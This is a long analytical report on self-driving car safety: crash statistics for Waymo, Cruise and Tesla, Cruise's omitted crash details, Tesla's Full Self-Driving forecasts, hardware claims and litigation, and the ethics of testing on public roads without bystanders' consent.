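Part of Waymo's advantage on injuries comes from empty cars. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 crashes IIHS counted, so fewer people could be hurt. That is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the software drives better, and empty cars also add traffic.

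Crash rates for small groups such as cyclists can mislead because they are often based on few crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists 1.19 times as often as human drivers did, but that was based on three crashes, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's longer record has 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 predicted by its human benchmark, so a ban based on the first figure would have been a mistake.

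Crash rates can also hide a change in the kinds of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types. This requires no mileage data, so it covers every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang used an AI model to sort the companies' accounts into the categories that federal statisticians use for human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes' share of the total was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large.

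In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times one hit it. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. The AI model classified the crash type correctly only 74% of the time, but correcting for its errors strengthens the single-vehicle result. The result for turning crashes is less certain.

The method can't detect a kind of crash that has no category of its own. For example, the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service would count as a collision with a pedestrian.

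### Cruise's crash and what the company left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her. It then lost track of her and pulled toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise tried to present this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. That may be true of the first collision, but Cruise had designed the car to pull over after some crashes and should have considered that someone might be under it. Most human drivers who had just hit a person would not move the car until they knew where that person was.

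Cruise's early accounts to the press and regulators left out the dragging. The company said it had shown officials the full video, but its staff didn't point out what happened after the first stop. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not initially seen that part of the video. On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide.

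In 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. The company also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors had put roughly $10 billion into Cruise before giving up on the robotaxi business that December, according to Machine Brief.

Nobody outside the company could tell whether Cruise had been safer than an average driver before the crash. IIHS counted 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise's mileage wasn't available. Regulators relied on Cruise to describe its own failures, and any safety case likewise depends on a company being honest about its failures.

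### School buses and school zones

Waymo's cars have had a milder form of the fault in the hypothetical fleet. By late 2025, the Austin school district had counted at least 19 times that school year when the cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. None would appear in a crash rate, because the cars didn't hit anyone. They still matter, because drivers must stop for school buses in case a child steps out unseen.

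In January 2026, federal investigators opened inquiries into the school bus incidents and into a Waymo car that had hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using a model, it estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

That may well be right about braking once the child came into view. But a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time might already have been going slower than 17 mph, and a model that starts from the Waymo car's speed doesn't account for that possibility.

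Tesla's robotaxis face a similar allegation. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The review covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA listed no crashes or injuries. The agency had not found a defect and was still deciding whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the fault should be fairly easy to reproduce, because school zones are in fixed places and operate at known times.

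### Whether driver assistance can grow into full autonomy

Tesla's robotaxis grew out of the technology it sells to customers as driver assistance. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called that route to full autonomy "a false summit". Waymo argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because human supervisors and simulations can mask unusual situations. It says companies should build a system for driverless use from the start, validate it on closed courses and then gain experience with nobody at the wheel.

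The post doesn't name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets it as a direct rebuke of the company. Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favor a company with years of testing.

Waymo is right that supervision hides errors. If a driver brakes early, the developer can't find out whether the car would have braked. Supervised miles therefore can't prove that a system is ready, but a system can become ready while it is supervised. Waymo still puts specialists behind the wheel when it introduces a new vehicle.

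Waymo's argument about sensors also goes further than its evidence. Waymo says its 200 million miles make it clear that cameras alone aren't enough. But its cars all had cameras, lidar and radar, so those miles show that cars with all three can drive safely, not how a driverless fleet with only cameras would have done.

Tesla argues that cheap cameras and learned software are enough. Elluswamy told investors that "so-called experts" had always insisted on lidar, radar, detailed maps and "the entire kitchen sink", and that the 380,000 miles had proved them wrong. Those miles prove that Tesla's approach can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, which many skeptics doubted, but they are too few to show that it does so as safely as a human driver, let alone as safely as Waymo.

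Waymo's cars have a separate safety system that checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks dangerous ones. This replaces some of what a supervising driver does, and a company that started with driver assistance could add something similar.

Tesla could do much to settle the dispute by publishing its unsupervised miles by city and month, along with full accounts of its crashes. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require such mileage reports from every operator. Over 10 million unsupervised miles on city streets, a fleet would have about 41 police-reportable crashes at the rate IIHS gives for human drivers and about 13 at Waymo's rate, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

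## What companies promised and what the systems could do

Tesla began selling Full Self-Driving as an option in October 2016, four years before any customer could use it on a city street. Early buyers paid mostly for what the company said their cars would later be able to do. Whether Tesla misled them depends on which of its claims they relied on, because a name, a description, a forecast and a term of sale can each mislead in a different way.

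### Four kinds of claim

A product name misleads when ordinary buyers think it means the product can do something it can't, even if everything else the company says is true. "Autopilot" is a borderline case. Pilots monitor an aircraft's autopilot, so the word could suit a system that needs supervision, but most car buyers have never used one.

In October 2016, Musk told reporters that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for Level 5, meaning driving anywhere without a human. He was describing the cars as they were then, but nobody could confirm the claim until someone had written software that drove that well. The claim was therefore also a prediction about how much computing power the software would need.

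A forecast is misleading if the speaker doesn't believe it or has no reasonable grounds for it, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. Each missed date weakens the grounds for the next forecast, unless something else has changed.

A promise is more serious when the buyer has paid for it. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021, and General Motors planned to launch driverless taxis in 2019. Both missed their dates, but neither had charged motorists in advance. Tesla sold FSD for up to $15,000 and promised that software updates would make the car fully autonomous, according to Electrek's *Tesla retroactively added ‘supervised’ to FSD contracts owners signed years ago* (2026). A company can make such a promise in good faith and still fail to deliver what the customer bought.

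### Tesla's forecasts and their outcomes

The 2016 statements below appear in the *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), which the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in a lawsuit by FSD buyers.

| Date | What Musk or Tesla said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | All new cars have the hardware for Level 5 | Tesla moved to new computers in 2019 and 2023, and said in 2026 that even the 2019 one isn't powerful enough |
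| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | In 2025, Tesla didn't dispute that it had yet to provide this ability |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and staff on board |
| November 2025 | Unsupervised FSD is a "few months away" | Customers still didn't have it in December 2026 |
| April 2026 | It will reach customers' cars "probably in the fourth quarter" | Version 15 began reaching customers in November, still supervised |
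| October 2026 | It will reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk made the November 2025 forecast at a shareholder meeting, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla FSD will allow ‘texting and driving’*. He prefaced the April 2026 forecast with "I'm just guessing here", according to the earnings call transcript in *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026). *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy gave the latest date on October's call. In eleven months, the expected arrival slipped from early 2026 to the spring of 2027.

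The latest forecast has better grounds than the older ones. Elluswamy said customers would get the same software that runs Tesla's robotaxis, and some of those cars now carry passengers with nobody supervising. Tesla had no robotaxis in 2019, when Musk said it would have more than a million "next year for sure".

Under Musk's 2019 plan, owners would also earn money by lending their cars to the robotaxi fleet. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Tesla now aims to admit the first customer-owned Model Ys in the second quarter of 2027 but hasn't explained what owners would earn or who would insure the cars.

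Tesla is trying to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would own a car they couldn't steer, months before Tesla expects to release software that could drive it for them.

### The 2016 demonstration video

Around the time of the hardware announcement, Tesla published a video of a car driving itself through traffic and parking. Its opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. The video was still on Tesla's website in August 2025, and at least one buyer has cited it as evidence of fraud, according to CBT News' *Tesla faces class action lawsuit over ‘misleading’ claims about FSD and autopilot*.

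Elluswamy described how Tesla made its 2016 self-driving video in 2022 testimony for a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, which Reuters reported in January 2023. He said the car followed a route Tesla had mapped in 3D beforehand, drivers took over during practice runs, and a test car hit a fence while trying to park. He said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could use in 2016.

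Prototype demonstrations often need rehearsal, and the car may well have driven the route in the video by itself. But viewers who saw only the caption and a successful trip would naturally conclude that the car could drive other routes too. If Tesla had disclosed the special map and the failed attempts, the same video would have been an honest demonstration of a prototype.

### Where Hardware 3 owners stand

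Tesla introduced its Hardware 3 computer, also called AI3, in 2019. In March of that year, Musk wrote that anyone who had bought FSD would get the new computer free, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Hardware 3 owners could be made whole this month* (2026). Tesla did fit it to many older cars without charge. In April 2019, Musk said that all the cars in production had the computing power and other hardware for full self-driving.

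Elon Musk became less confident after Hardware 4 arrived in 2023. On an earnings call quoted in the court's order, he said Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of Hardware 3 owners who had bought FSD. He said this would be "painful and difficult, but we'll get it done", and that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

In April 2026, he told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving. The bottleneck is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the computer can move data between its memory and its processor. Hardware 3 can move 48 gigabytes per second, one-eighth of Hardware 4's 384. The processor has to read a large neural network's numerical weights from memory repeatedly, so a faster processor wouldn't help much if it spent most of its time waiting for them.

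Musk offered FSD buyers a discounted trade-in or a retrofit with a new computer and new cameras. He said service centers would be too slow for the retrofits, so Tesla would need small factories in major cities. By August, Tesla had given no timetable. Meanwhile, an independent team had converted a 2022 Model 3 and had it driving with the first of its new cameras working, according to 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026). Adapters let the team keep the camera cables.

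One working car doesn't show that Tesla could do this cheaply at scale. The same article cites an analyst's estimate that a paid retrofit might cost $3,000 to $5,000. At that price, converting all roughly four million Hardware 3 cars would cost $12 billion to $20 billion. Converting only FSD buyers' cars would cost much less, but Tesla hasn't published how many buyers there are.

In October, shareholders tried to get Tesla to answer a question about free upgrades. It ranked fifth in an online vote before the earnings call, backed by 652,900 shares. Lambert reports that Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions.

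At the annual meeting on December 3, 2026, an owner asked Musk whether Hardware 3 customers could transfer FSD to a new car and get a discount on it. Musk said yes but gave no amount, date or conditions, according to 新浪汽车's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). Hale's *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* (2026) found that two days later, Tesla's transfer page still listed the program as having ended on March 31.

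Transferring FSD to another car would preserve the software's value, but the owner has to buy that car and, for now, would still have to supervise it. Owners who keep their old cars have "v14 lite", a reduced version of FSD that they must also supervise.

### What people take a name to mean

In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers, who were told the names of driver-assistance systems but not which carmakers sold them. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the four other names, which included Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist. About 6% thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

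"Autopilot" was also the best known of the five names, so some people were probably responding to Tesla's reputation or to videos they had seen. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of an American motoring club, avoided this problem in 2020 by inventing names. It taught 90 people about the same driver-assistance system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for others. People in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to think the system could handle situations it wasn't designed for.

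But the two groups also got different training, which emphasized convenience and capability for AutonoDrive and limits for DriveAssist. The study therefore shows that a name and a sales pitch together can raise expectations, but not how much the name contributes.

A system's name may matter less once people own the car, since a later IIHS survey found that regular users of Super Cruise were more overconfident than those of Autopilot.

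None of these studies tested the name "Full Self-Driving". It describes a more specific ability than "Autopilot" does, so it could mislead newcomers more. FSD owners, however, get regular reminders that they must watch the road.

### California's case against the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, and it can suspend a license over misleading advertising. It objected to Tesla's terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on the company's website about trips that would require no action by the person in the driver's seat. The DMV dates its formal accusations to November 2023, though newspapers had reported on the case in 2022.

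Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in July 2025. According to Electrek (2026), one of Tesla's defenses was that the department had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, since a company may take years of silence as permission, but it does not change what a customer understood when reading the website.

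Cox found both names misleading. Her ruling placed Tesla's naming in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". She proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days.

The California DMV adopted her findings on December 16, 2025, but softened the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

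Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and avoided a suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It kept the name "Full Self-Driving" because the department accepted that adding "(Supervised)" had made it clear that a driver was needed. Britain and China have also limited how companies advertise such systems.

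The case changed Tesla's marketing, but people who had already bought FSD received no money from it. Buyers have since used the ruling in their own lawsuits, including one filed in June 2026 under Kentucky law. That suit seeks to represent owners in 27 states, according to Electrek.

### The buyers' class action

Five owners sued Tesla in September 2022. Most FSD buyers had accepted a contract that sends disputes to private arbitration, and in 2023 a judge ordered four of the five owners to arbitrate. He dismissed the fifth owner's claims because they were filed too late, according to Carrier Management (2023), but the court allowed an amended complaint. In May 2024 the court dismissed the warranty claims and let claims of fraud and negligence proceed.

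The remaining plaintiff, Thomas LoSavio, paid $8,000 in early 2017 for FSD and a related package called Enhanced Autopilot. He says he relied on the statement that the car had the necessary hardware and on the prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country.

In August 2025, the court let him represent other Californians who had bought or subscribed to FSD and weren't bound by arbitration. The classes cover purchases from October 2016 to July 2024, shortly before Tesla removed the hardware statement from its website. They contain roughly 3,000 owners, according to Particle News. If each got back $15,000, the highest price Tesla charged for FSD, the total would be $45 million, though the legal precedent could be worth much more to other buyers.

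To sue as a group, buyers had to show that nearly all of them had probably seen the same statement. Tesla doesn't buy traditional advertising or use independent dealers, so its website was the main source of detailed information about FSD. The court inferred that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars would have read the page where the hardware statement appeared.

It didn't make the same inference about the cross-country drive. Musk had posted about the drive on Twitter, but one post drew only about 300 engagements and another about 2,000. Most buyers never saw the false forecast, so it can't explain why they bought FSD.

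Tesla appealed, and the trial court paused the case in January 2026. Tesla argues that nothing proves every class member saw the hardware statement (Chiem, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify Self-Driving False Ad Class*, 2026). LoSavio filed his reply in April (Mealey's, *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims*, 2026). Certification only lets the buyers try together to prove that Tesla deceived them, and neither court has decided whether it did.

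### The dispute over purchase records

Owners who want refunds need to show what they bought, and some say Tesla's records have changed. Oliver Abcarius paid for FSD on August 12, 2019. When he looked up the agreement in his Tesla account in 2026, its title included the word "Supervised", which Tesla added to the product's name in 2024. Gizmodo, citing a screenshot published by Electrek, reported that the link to the document didn't work.

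His wife's 2020 purchase agreement, which included FSD, wouldn't open either. Abcarius said every document without FSD details opened normally on both accounts. Electrek confirmed that several other owners had the same problem and suggested it could amount to destroying evidence.

The new title may have a more innocent explanation. If Tesla's website looks up each product's current name, renaming FSD would relabel every old order automatically. The renaming could also have broken the links, but it's an odd coincidence that only FSD documents failed. Tesla could settle the matter by giving each owner a copy of the agreement as signed.

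Tesla's public statements are easier to recover. In August 2024 Tesla deleted the 2016 blog post that contained the hardware claim, but the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, still has a copy. In the class action order, the court uses the same archive to date Tesla's Autopilot page.

### Whether a warning can cure a false name

Tesla's main defense is that it told customers to supervise the car. Its website, manuals and on-screen messages include this instruction, and drivers must accept warnings before using the features. In the class action, Tesla cited written material stating that the technology was for "driver assistance" and "NOT to replace the driver", according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025).

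Similar evidence helped Tesla in another case in December 2025, when a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors who said Musk had exaggerated the safety of Tesla's technology. The judges noted that Tesla had said the system needed a "fully attentive driver", so Musk had in effect claimed that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports.

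A warning works best when it clarifies a vague word. One clear sentence can explain to someone unsure what "Autopilot" means that the driver must watch the road. "Full Self-Driving" is harder to correct with a warning, because a car that needs supervision doesn't fully drive itself. The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" therefore contradicts itself, and the buyer has to work out which part is true. It is still a big improvement on the old name, because the correction now appears wherever the name does.

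Warnings in a manual are weaker because customers usually read them after paying, if at all. Some lawyers also doubt that warnings can make up for a product's design. Vincent quotes Tab Turner, who specializes in vehicle defect cases, as saying that "warnings alone are never the answer to a design problem".

Even a perfect warning about supervision wouldn't correct the claim about hardware. Customers who are told to watch the road learn how to use the car today, but not that its computer will never be powerful enough for unsupervised driving. A buyer could have followed every warning for years and still have paid for a capability the car couldn't gain.

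Tesla warned that full self-driving depended on further validation and regulatory approval. The warning let buyers know that it might arrive late, but also implied that regulators were part of the delay. LoSavio's side presented evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a Level 3 or higher vehicle in California. In 2020, Tesla told the state in letters that the finished city-streets feature would stay at Level 2, which would also have been useful for buyers to know.

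Tesla can also argue that its forecasts were opinions, which is a good defense of a sincere guess such as Musk's in April 2026. Under the stricter professional code that Vincent applies to Tesla, software engineers should avoid even claims that seem "speculative". Under California's fraud law, as the court describes it, the question is whether Tesla knew a statement was false or had no reasonable grounds for it. Musk says the company once believed Hardware 3 would be enough. That may be true, and it would help Tesla against an accusation of lying, but it doesn't show what tests or calculations supported the claim in 2016.

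Under California's consumer laws, the question is whether a reasonable buyer would have considered the false statement important. That weakens the argument that no buyer has been shown to be deceived, although many owners clearly understood that they had to supervise, and people who renew a monthly subscription know how the car drives. A marketing expert hired by the plaintiffs said drivers wouldn't have spent thousands of dollars on FSD had they known the truth about their cars. He may be overstating it, since some enthusiasts probably would have. Tesla could have found out whether buyers would still pay by telling them at checkout that the car might need a new computer and might never drive unsupervised.

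## Consent of buyers and of everyone else on the road

An FSD buyer who feels misled can sue over the purchase. A pedestrian who crosses in front of the car has bought nothing and accepted no warning, and usually can't tell whether a person or software is driving. Critics of public road testing object to this with an argument that borrows from the ethics of medical research:

1. Releasing unfinished driving automation to customers is an experiment.
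2. Anyone who runs an experiment that puts people at risk needs their consent or an accepted substitute for it.
3. Bystanders have not consented, and the companies have no accepted substitute.
4. The release therefore wrongs bystanders.

Nobody has to get hurt for the argument to work, so a good crash record can't refute it by itself.

### Whether a release is an experiment

The Common Rule, the main American policy on research with human subjects, defines research as a "systematic investigation" designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, argue that testing autonomous vehicles on public roads fits that definition. The rule applies only to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so they cite it for its ethical norms, not as law. They are writing about companies' test fleets, but releasing a feature to customers is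 similar when the developer relies on drivers to catch faults it is still fixing.

Tesla could reply that it is improving a product, and that knowledge it keeps to itself isn't generalizable. However, in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (2024), Joost Mollen, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, finds no good reason to hold university scientists to strict rules while exempting companies that run similar tests on the public. He is right that a pedestrian's risk doesn't depend on who pays for the research. But his point about consistency could also justify relaxing the rules for scientists.

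Whether a release counts as an experiment may matter less than the critics think. Suppose two carmakers release equally faulty software, but only one collects video of the failures and fixes them. Only that company is experimenting, yet both put pedestrians in the same danger on the first day. A year later, the company that fixed nothing is probably more dangerous. If the releases wrong anyone, it must be because they endanger people rather than because a company learns from them.

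### Whether experiments need consent

The demand for consent goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners. Research ethicists have since resisted sacrificing a few people to benefit many. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* notes that scholars often trace this resistance to Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means.

Most fields outside medicine and universities neither require consent for experiments nor customarily ask for it, as jefftk (2019) pointed out to a critic of Uber's road tests in *Experiments and Consent*. But road tests can physically injure people, unlike a shop's trial of a new web page. Custom also isn't much of a defense. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) describes how Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds,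 and critics rejected the claim that those users had consented by accepting its data policy.

A more awkward objection is that medical researchers don't have to get bystanders' consent either. In some studies, doctors deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, and the volunteers could then infect their neighbors. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, US regulations set no specific limit on the risk to people outside the study and don't require their consent. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of volunteers and bystanders.

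Critics of Tesla can still argue that a company that puts people in serious danger without asking them should be able to justify it to those people, and that someone outside the company should check the justification. This claim seems right, but it is weaker than accusing Tesla of breaking rules that medicine follows, which critics can't simply do.

### Whether buyers give informed consent

Millar and Heppner propose a minimum standard for informed consent in public tests of robots and AI. The developer should tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, explain its nature and purpose, describe the foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. They add that typical software license agreements don't meet this standard.

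The requirement for consent that FSD meets best is the ability to opt out. An owner can switch it off at any moment, although someone who paid thousands of dollars for it loses the benefit of that purchase by leaving it off. Tesla has disclosed the experiment less clearly since it dropped the word "Beta" from the name.

Tesla warned frankly in 2020 that FSD "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", but didn't say how often this would happen. People can consent to risks that nobody has measured, as volunteers do in the first human trial of a drug, but researchers should tell them that the risks are unmeasured. Tesla's customers instead see its flawed claim about major collisions, and they have to reconcile the warnings with the name "Full Self-Driving". The insurance institute's survey suggests that many owners don't absorb those warnings.

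NHTSA estimates that informed consent takes an average of 20 minutes in one of its studies of how people interact with driving automation, which is longer than an FSD customer spends accepting warnings on the car's screen. Longer forms don't guarantee understanding, though, and an enthusiast who has watched hours of videos of FSD's mistakes may know more about its risks than most research volunteers know about the risks of their studies.

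Consent goes out of date when the software is updated, because an owner who accepted the risks of one version of FSD may be supervising another a few weeks later. Canadian rules for federally funded research require consent before a project starts and throughout it, according to Millar and Heppner. If release notes list only improvements, owners can't tell what has gotten worse, and Tesla may not know yet either. It could at least list known faults with each update, as industry guidance already recommends doing for professional safety drivers.

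Other people in the car may never see the warnings. The National Academies' *Secondary Driver Consent Form* comes from a study that put cameras and sensors in people's cars. Anyone else who regularly drove those cars got their own form and could decline. A Tesla owner's passengers get nothing comparable, even though they face the same crash risk. Small children can't ask the owner to switch FSD off, as an adult passenger could.

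Consent is a matter of degree. An owner who has used FSD for a year and seen it fail has probably given something close to informed consent. Consent is much weaker from someone on a free trial who has never seen it make a serious mistake. Even a perfectly informed owner can't accept the risk on behalf of other people on the road, such as cyclists.

### Why nobody can ask the bystanders

Uber couldn't have asked for Elaine Herzberg's consent before its test car killed her in Tempe in 2018, because it had no way of knowing she would cross the car's path. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025) uses her death as an example of the "identification problem". If researchers don't know whom a test will affect, they also can't let those people opt out, explain the test to them afterward or give extra protection to those who are vulnerable.

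Mollen thinks the problem extends to compensating people for harm. That seems less true of cars, because the victim of a crash is usually easy to find. A company could promise to cover bystanders' injuries without making them prove that anyone was at fault, which would remove one unfairness even though it wouldn't amount to consent.

Companies could also tell the public about a test even if they can't ask each person. Mollen quotes the political scientists McDermott and Hatemi, who write, "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." They suggest billboards, broadcasts and phone notifications. Notice would help people who want to complain or take extra care. But someone who has to cross the road to get to work can't refuse to take part, and they can't avoid FSD by choosing another road because it operates almost everywhere.

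### What separates this from ordinary road risk

Everyone on a road faces dangers they never individually agreed to, such as those from learner drivers and new car models. A reader commenting on *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* argued that people who use public roads "knowingly and voluntarily" accept some risk. That argument can't justify every danger, since few people can avoid roads and nobody thinks pedestrians have agreed to drunk drivers. But if every driver needed every pedestrian's consent, nobody could drive. Anyone who objects to unfinished automation therefore has to identify a problem that ordinary driving doesn't have.

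People who never agreed to the testing could object to the size of the risk. Suppose one passing car in a hundred uses Tesla's FSD, and FSD is twice as dangerous to pedestrians as a human driver. A pedestrian's total risk from traffic would rise by only 1%, but in a country where cars kill 7,000 pedestrians a year, that would mean about 70 more deaths annually. If FSD supervised by a driver is safer for pedestrians than a human driving alone, the risk falls and this objection no longer applies. Tesla's published collision figures can't show whether FSD raises or lowers the risk, since they can leave out pedestrian deaths.

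Novelty also matters, but less over time. Pedestrians have learned to judge from a driver's face or a slowing car whether it is safe to cross, and software may behave in ways they don't expect. The first cars presumably did too. Novelty is a good reason to start testing slowly and monitor it closely, but it can't justify a permanent ban.

Unlike learner drivers, cars that share software can also all acquire the same fault at once. Suppose an update introduces a dangerous error that occurs once in 100,000 trips, and a million cars make two trips a day. The error would happen 20 times a day across the fleet, but a single owner would meet it about once in 137 years, too rarely to learn to expect it. A driving instructor quickly finds out what a pupil does badly. Shared software also makes the error easier to fix, since one correction can reach every car. Whether the fleet is better or worse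 than a million separate learners depends on how quickly the company notices the error.

The strongest ground for complaint seems to be the lack of an outside check on Tesla. The company itself decides which faults are acceptable, how many cars get the software and what the public learns about the results. A learner driver, by contrast, has to follow rules set by the state and pass its test before driving alone. Private profit doesn't set FSD apart, because taxi and delivery companies also make money from driving that endangers other people. Research ethics has several ways of providing an outside check.

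### The tools of research ethics

In medical research, an institutional review board, a committee independent of the researchers, examines a study before it starts. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* describes two ways American researchers can proceed without consent. The Common Rule allows a waiver if the study poses only minimal risk, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a separate exception for emergency research.

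Minimal risk usually means no more risk than people ordinarily encounter in daily life, so a 1% increase in traffic risk might well qualify. But *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* points out that comparing research with other activities doesn't explain why the risks of those activities are acceptable. This problem is especially clear on roads, where everyday driving already causes thousands of deaths.

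The emergency exception covers patients such as those who arrive unconscious and need an experimental treatment before doctors can reach their families. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls it a "narrow exception". The table compares the main conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* with Tesla's releases of FSD to American customers.

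| Condition for emergency research | FSD and bystanders |
|---|---|
| The person's life is in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Not met, since a pedestrian on the sidewalk needs no treatment |
| Consent isn't feasible, and researchers can't identify likely participants in advance | Met |
| The person may benefit directly | Met only if FSD makes the car safer for that bystander |
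| Researchers consult the community beforehand | Not required |
| Researchers publish the plans and risks beforehand and the results afterward | Partly met by Tesla's release notes and safety figures |
| An independent committee monitors the data | Not required, though NHTSA can investigate |

FSD wouldn't qualify for the exception, and Goedicke and colleagues don't claim that road testing would. They use the exception as a model for finding a substitute when individual consent is impossible. They think approval by public authorities can largely replace community consultation if companies give the authorities enough information to make a real decision.

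This substitute is reasonable for a robotaxi service that needs a permit for a particular city. It hardly applies to Tesla's releases to American customers, because carmakers don't need that kind of approval for driver assistance. It is also hard to say which community should decide about a feature that works almost everywhere. A national majority made up mostly of drivers might accept risks that fall on pedestrians.

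Research ethics also limits what testers may take away from people. Doctors who test a new treatment generally can't deny patients the best existing one. Millar and Heppner apply this to Uber, which had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during its tests to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The insurance institute's chief research officer thought the braking system might have prevented Herzberg's death. By the same principle, Tesla shouldn't relax its monitoring of drivers' phone use while the software still depends on them to catch mistakes.

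Millar and Heppner also suggest that companies report harmful events and stop testing if harm passes an agreed threshold. For example, suppose a new version should have no more than one airbag crash per 5 million miles, close to Tesla's figure for FSD, and Tesla first gives it to a tenth of its users. Over 50 million miles, those users should have about 10 such crashes. If Tesla had to withdraw the version after 16, it would withdraw an acceptable version about 5% of the time and one twice as dangerous about 84% of the time.

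At the rate customers were driving in the spring of 2026, a tenth of them would take about 25 days to cover that distance. Tesla released the four versions of 14.3 about 23 days apart on average, so the next version would have arrived before the trial of the previous one ended. A practical rule would need either slower releases or a warning sign that occurs more often, such as emergency braking.

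In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, London and Danks (2018) propose building these checks into a staged system modeled on drug approval. Developers would begin with simulation and controlled sites, then move to closely monitored road tests, starting in easy conditions. Regulators would review the vehicle again whenever the developer changed its software, its hardware or where it could go. Reason's *Self-driving vehicles* objects to a similar proposal on the grounds that delaying safer cars would kill people. Whether delay would kill people depends on how many lives early release saves.

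### Sharing data with the public

Goedicke and colleagues want companies to repay the public partly with data. If one company's car meets a dangerous situation, its competitors could test their own software against it without exposing more people to the same danger. Under their proposal, companies would share more as events became more serious:

- In normal driving, enough to show how the car behaves around other people, in close to real time
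- After a safety driver takes over, enough for other companies to reconstruct the situation
- After a collision, as much as possible, so that investigators can find the cause

Companies would deliver information on takeovers and collisions within one to two weeks. An independent organization would manage access to it, as the nonprofit MITRE does for American aviation safety data.

Developers probably won't voluntarily disclose enough for others to learn from their tests. Goedicke and colleagues found that many of Waymo's reports to California explained takeovers as "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances". No other developer could learn anything from that explanation. Singapore, by contrast, required test vehicles to carry a recorder that stored data in a government-approved format.

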